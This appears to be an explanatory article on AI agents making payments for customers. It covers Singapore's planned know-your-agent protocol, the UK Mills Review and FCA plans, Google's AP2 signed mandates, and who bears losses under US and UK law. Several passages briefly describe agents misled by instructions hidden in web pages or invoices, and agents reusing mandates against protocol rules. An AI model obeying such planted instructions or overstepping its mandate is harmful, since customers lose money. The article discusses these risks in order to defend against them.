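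In one week of February 2026, the Chinese payment company Alipay processed 120 million transactions started by agents (Mills, 2026, *The Mills Review*). The US investment platform Robinhood lets customers connect their own agents to trade and make credit card purchases for them. A bank that receives a request from a customer's agent has to decide whether to accept it, what limits to apply, and who pays if the agent has made a mistake.

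### Singapore's plan to identify agents

Some customers give an agent their password. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, advised against this in his speech *Advancing the Future of Finance* on 19 November 2026. *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026) quotes his reason, that there is "insufficient assurance of safety".

A password usually gives an agent far more power than it needs. A customer may want an agent only to pay the phone bill, but the password may also let it add payees, raise limits or apply for a loan. The bank can't set tighter limits for the agent because it can't tell the agent from the customer. To stop the agent, the customer has to change the password.

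MAS plans to develop a "know your agent" protocol, a common way for a customer's agent to identify itself to a bank. The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that banks already have to make. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) lists what the protocol would tell a bank. For the treasury agent, it might work like this:

| What the bank would learn | Example | How the bank could use it |
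|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | The agent's registered number | Refuse an impostor |
| Whom it represents | The manufacturer | Match it to a customer's account |
| Its authority | The finance director appointed it | Check that the director has the power to do so |
| Its mandate | Supplier payments up to £10,000 each | Refuse a payment of £12,000 |
| Its origin and reliability | The supplier, the model version and test results | Set lower limits for an untested agent |

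Reliability will probably be the hardest of these to establish, because it can change with every update.

The protocol could also make some banks uncomfortable, because a bank that holds a copy of the £10,000 limit can't reasonably deny responsibility for a £12,000 payment, as it could if it had never seen the limit. This gives the bank a strong reason to enforce the limit, which would benefit customers, but a cautious bank may prefer to refuse agents altogether.

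MAS will also set up a sandbox, a controlled trial, with the Future of Finance Institute, using digital money such as tokenised deposits, which are ordinary bank deposits recorded on a programmable platform. In one of its two uses, which is close to the manufacturer's case, an agent would monitor a company's cash and the payments due, decide when and where to move money, and make the permitted transfers. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction. If the company allowed £10,000 a payment and the bank only £5,000, the agent could pay up to £5,000 at a time.

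The sandbox's other use is payments by customers' agents. Banks and payment firms would verify an agent's identity and authority before moving money. Singapore's government seems to take this work seriously, since it made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for finance (Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

### What British customers want and what the FCA plans

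Mills commissioned an online survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, run from 21 to 29 April 2026. The survey described three services and asked people whether they would use them.

| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---|
| Review accounts and make recommendations | 36% |
| Take actions, asking permission each time | 30% |
| Act alone on instructions or goals set in advance | 20% |

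Among people who already use AI, 28% said they would use the service that acts alone. The products were hypothetical, and people often say they would use something they never try. But the answers could also underestimate demand, since few people in Britain have seen such an agent work well.

Two-thirds of customers were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong, but only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to compensation after following financial advice from a general-purpose AI service. Mills classes 19% of people as "optimists", who are confident with AI but less aware of its limitations. The first people to let an agent handle their money may therefore be those who have thought least about what happens if it goes wrong.

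According to Mills, British rules are not ready for such agents. The UK has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. Its payment rules assume that a person approves each payment. Open banking lets outside companies use a customer's bank data and start payments. It relies on the customer clicking "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that acts over several weeks.

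The review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. This would set minimum conditions for an agent acting for a consumer, including a verifiable mandate that states its scope and limits and how the customer can revoke it. Mills gives four ways to build the framework:

- a dedicated protocol for agents in finance
- standards within open finance, a planned extension of open banking to products such as savings and insurance
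- principles agreed with international bodies
- a protocol shared with regulators of other industries

Mills prefers to work through open finance, because the FCA has already started on it and it covers more than payments. But people may adopt agents faster than open finance develops. A dedicated protocol could come first, and Mills accepts that the FCA could do both.

The review is advice to the FCA's board and changes no rules, as Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) points out. The FCA has since taken up the idea, announcing plans in October for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

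In November the FCA told firms to prepare for customers who use agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. For now, each bank has to answer these questions itself. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

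### How a signed payment mandate works

Technology companies have worked out more of the details than regulators have. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) launched with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version covered purchases that the customer approves on the spot. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made while the customer is away.

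AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes £280 to £380 in the document, the check fails.

Suppose the manufacturer's clerk asks an agent to buy a label printer. If the clerk is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The shop sends the agent a basket containing one printer at £280, with the shop's signature.
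2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, which covers what the company is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers how it will pay. Both contain a hash of the shop's basket, so neither works for a different basket.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the clerk the basket and the price. The clerk signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider, which holds the company's card details, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment credential for this purchase.
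5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches its basket. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for the same basket.
6. The shop and the processor return receipts, which the agent keeps.

The trusted surface must not use a language model, and ordinary software must make all the checks. AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. An agent that has read a malicious web page could prepare a mandate for the wrong item, but it couldn't forge the clerk's signature.

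If the clerk is going to be away, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a final basket. The clerk might allow one label printer from either of two shops, for at most £300, before 5 p.m. on Friday. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the job.

When the agent finds a printer, it writes "closed" mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. The shop and the credential provider each receive the agent's closed mandate and the clerk's limits that apply to them. They check both signatures, then confirm that the purchase is within those limits. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider and not to the shop. This is useful because a shop that knew the clerk would pay £300 might stop offering the printer for £280.

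An agent could try to use the same open mandates at both shops. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting them again unless the previous attempt was rejected. But a faulty agent may ignore that rule, and each shop sees only its own sale. The credential provider sees both payments, so it is best placed to refuse the second one.

The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent, so the bank can recognise that agent's purchases and cancel its token without cancelling the card. In October 2025, Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their requests to shops' websites so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown programs. In July 2026, Mills described both networks as piloting payments by agents. The review warned that the market's schemes don't work together, and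 that each platform has its own rules on liability and on how customers revoke an agent's authority.

### What a signature does not prove

Suppose the clerk told the agent that the printer must take the company's 60 mm labels, and the agent bought one that takes only 50 mm labels. The printer cost £280, came from a permitted shop and arrived on time. Every signature is valid, but the company can't use it.

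| Question in a dispute | Can the signed records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the price after the signature? | Yes |
| Did this agent have permission to spend up to £300? | Yes |
| Did the shop charge for the basket that it offered? | Yes |
| Did the clerk have the company's authority to sign? | No, unless the company has registered who may sign |
| Was this the printer that the clerk wanted? | No |

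The clerk could try to make the label width one of the signed limits. Under AP2, a new kind of limit needs a defined format and an exact method for checking it. A width in millimetres can meet these requirements if shops list it in their baskets. A request such as "a reliable printer" is much harder to turn into a limit, because no simple program can test whether the agent has followed it.

The clerk's presence helps less than it might seem. The screen in step 3 may show the model number and price without the label width, and a tired clerk may not read the width even if it is there. The signature therefore proves that the clerk approved the basket without showing whether they understood it.

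A valid mandate may not carry the customer's signature, because AP2 also lets shops and credential providers trust mandates signed by agent providers on an approved list. The record then shows that the provider vouched for the customer, which is weaker evidence if the customer's complaint is against that provider.

AP2 can supply evidence of who signed what in a dispute, but it doesn't set the rules for resolving one. The law or a contract has to determine who pays.

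### Who bears the loss under current law

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The bank must then cover most of the loss. If a thief uses a stolen card, a consumer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50.

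If a consumer gives someone a card or password and permission to make transfers, the consumer is fully liable for transfers that exceed the permission until they tell the bank that the person no longer has authority. For example, if a customer in Ohio asks a nephew to pay a $500 bill and the nephew sends $5,000, the customer bears the loss.

The rule is less clear for an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, so the customer made the transfer. It could also argue that the customer gave the password to the agent's supplier, which is an organisation. The customer would lose under either argument. The customer could reply that nobody with authority made the transfer, so the bank should refund it, but this is probably the weaker case.

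Customers may also have less protection if a fraudster manipulates their agent than if the fraudster steals their password. Regulation E protects a consumer whose password a fraudster obtained by deception. But a fraudster who hides instructions to the agent in an invoice doesn't need the password, because the agent already has it.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. If the bank has agreed to accept instructions from a customer's agent, a payment the agent requests will probably count as authorised even if the customer had told the agent not to make it, provided the bank never saw that instruction. The customer would then have to try to recover the money from the agent's supplier.

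If the bank never agreed to deal with an agent, the customer has a better argument that the payment was unauthorised. A record of a correct login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss if a thief used their card or login. Customers bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their login. A bank would probably argue that giving it to an agent was grossly negligent, especially if the bank had warned against it. EU law is similar, with a limit of €50.

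The UK and EU also require strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the check must also be specific to the amount and the payee. This suits a customer who approves a £280 basket from a named shop, but not one who lets an agent spend up to £300 at either of two shops and is unavailable to approve the final payment.

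There are narrow exceptions. A bank can skip the check for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, or for payees on the customer's trusted list. A shop can also take later payments under an agreement that the customer authenticated at the start. UK customers have eight weeks to ask for a refund of such a payment if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the shop took more than the customer could reasonably have expected. This could help a customer whose agent let a shop charge £3,000, but it wouldn't help with the £280 printer, because the clerk expected that price.

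These protections are mainly for consumers. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and a UK bank can agree different terms with a company of the manufacturer's size. In the US, state law generally makes a business bear the loss from a payment if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The manufacturer's contract with its bank therefore matters more than the general law. The finance director should ask the bank to enforce the £10,000 limit and the list of suppliers, and to bear the loss if it makes a payment that exceeds the limit or goes to anyone not on the list.

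### Proposals for sharing the loss

When an agent makes a mistake, someone else has to bear the loss. Mills cites statements by the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality and can't be sued.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | It can block payments, and it can spread losses over many customers | It usually can't see the customer's instructions |
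| The agent's supplier | It can test the agent and fix faults | It may be too small to pay, or its contract may exclude liability |
| The customer | They chose the agent and wrote the instructions | They can't inspect the model, and one loss could ruin them |
| An insurer | It can turn a rare large loss into a small regular cost | It may face many claims at once |

Making banks pay for all losses would protect customers most but could leave them with agents that do very little. Mills argues that a firm that can't clearly assign liability for an outside agent's mistakes will probably ask the customer to confirm each step. If that meant 20 requests a week, for example, the customer would be delegating little.

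Making customers pay for their agents' mistakes is simple and gives them a reason to write careful instructions and set low limits. But most customers can't tell whether an agent makes one mistake in 100 payments or one in 10,000. The supplier can find out much more easily, and it will test more carefully if it has to pay for mistakes.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, which combines supplier liability with insurance. The paper points out that other industries rarely rely on trust alone. For example, a builder may provide a performance bond, under which an insurer pays the client if the builder fails to finish. Three of the paper's seven authors work for companies with an interest in agent commerce, so they may benefit if people adopt the standard.

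The proposal separates jobs by what the customer puts at risk. If an agent writes a market report, the customer can lose only the fee, so a third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it to the supplier only after someone has checked the report. If an agent exchanges currency, it needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. Escrow for the fee doesn't protect that money, so the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, who assesses the job, charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer for specified failures. The underwriter may require the supplier to put up collateral, which the supplier loses if a covered failure occurs.

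Suppose the manufacturer uses an outside agent to exchange £50,000 for euros, and one such job in 500 loses all the money. The average loss is £100 a job, so an underwriter might charge £150 to cover its costs and make a profit. If the supplier puts up £10,000 of collateral, the underwriter's average loss falls to £80. An agent that has done only 300 jobs, all without error, could have an error rate as high as 1%, which would make the average loss £500. New agents would therefore be expensive to insure, which is a reasonable incentive to test them on small jobs first.

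Insurance is harder to provide when one fault can make many jobs fail at once. If the underwriter covers 1,000 such jobs in a day at £150 each, it collects £150,000. If a faulty model update then makes 10% of the jobs fail, it owes £5 million before it claims any collateral. An underwriter would have to limit how much it insures on any one model, just as a home insurer avoids covering every house in the same valley. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), from a different group, also proposes an insurance system for agents.

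Insurers also need a way to decide whether the agent failed. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the parties sign an agreement before the job that states the task, the tests for success and the deadlines for claims. An evaluator can check the result and settle disputes. Unlike a signed mandate, the standard lets a person judge requirements that software can't test. That would be too expensive for a £280 printer purchase but could be worthwhile for a £50,000 currency exchange. Hua and colleagues studied the standard in a simulation, so it isn't yet known whether real underwriters would offer cover at a price customers would pay.

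A fair arrangement would place each loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. If the bank received the mandate and paid £12,000 despite the £10,000 limit, the bank should pay. If the clerk clearly asked for a printer that takes 60 mm labels and the agent bought the wrong one, the agent's supplier should pay. If the clerk never mentioned the width, the company should bear the cost. Consumers should also have a cap on their losses, as they do when a thief uses their card, because few of them can write instructions that leave no gaps.

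This arrangement depends on good records. Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the Mills Review, advises firms to record the customer, the agent, the mandate in force at the time, the data and instructions behind the action, and the result. The bank will have only some of this, and the agent's supplier may have the rest. The manufacturer should keep its own copy of every instruction it gives the agent, because in a dispute the bank and the supplier could both have a reason to blame the clerk.
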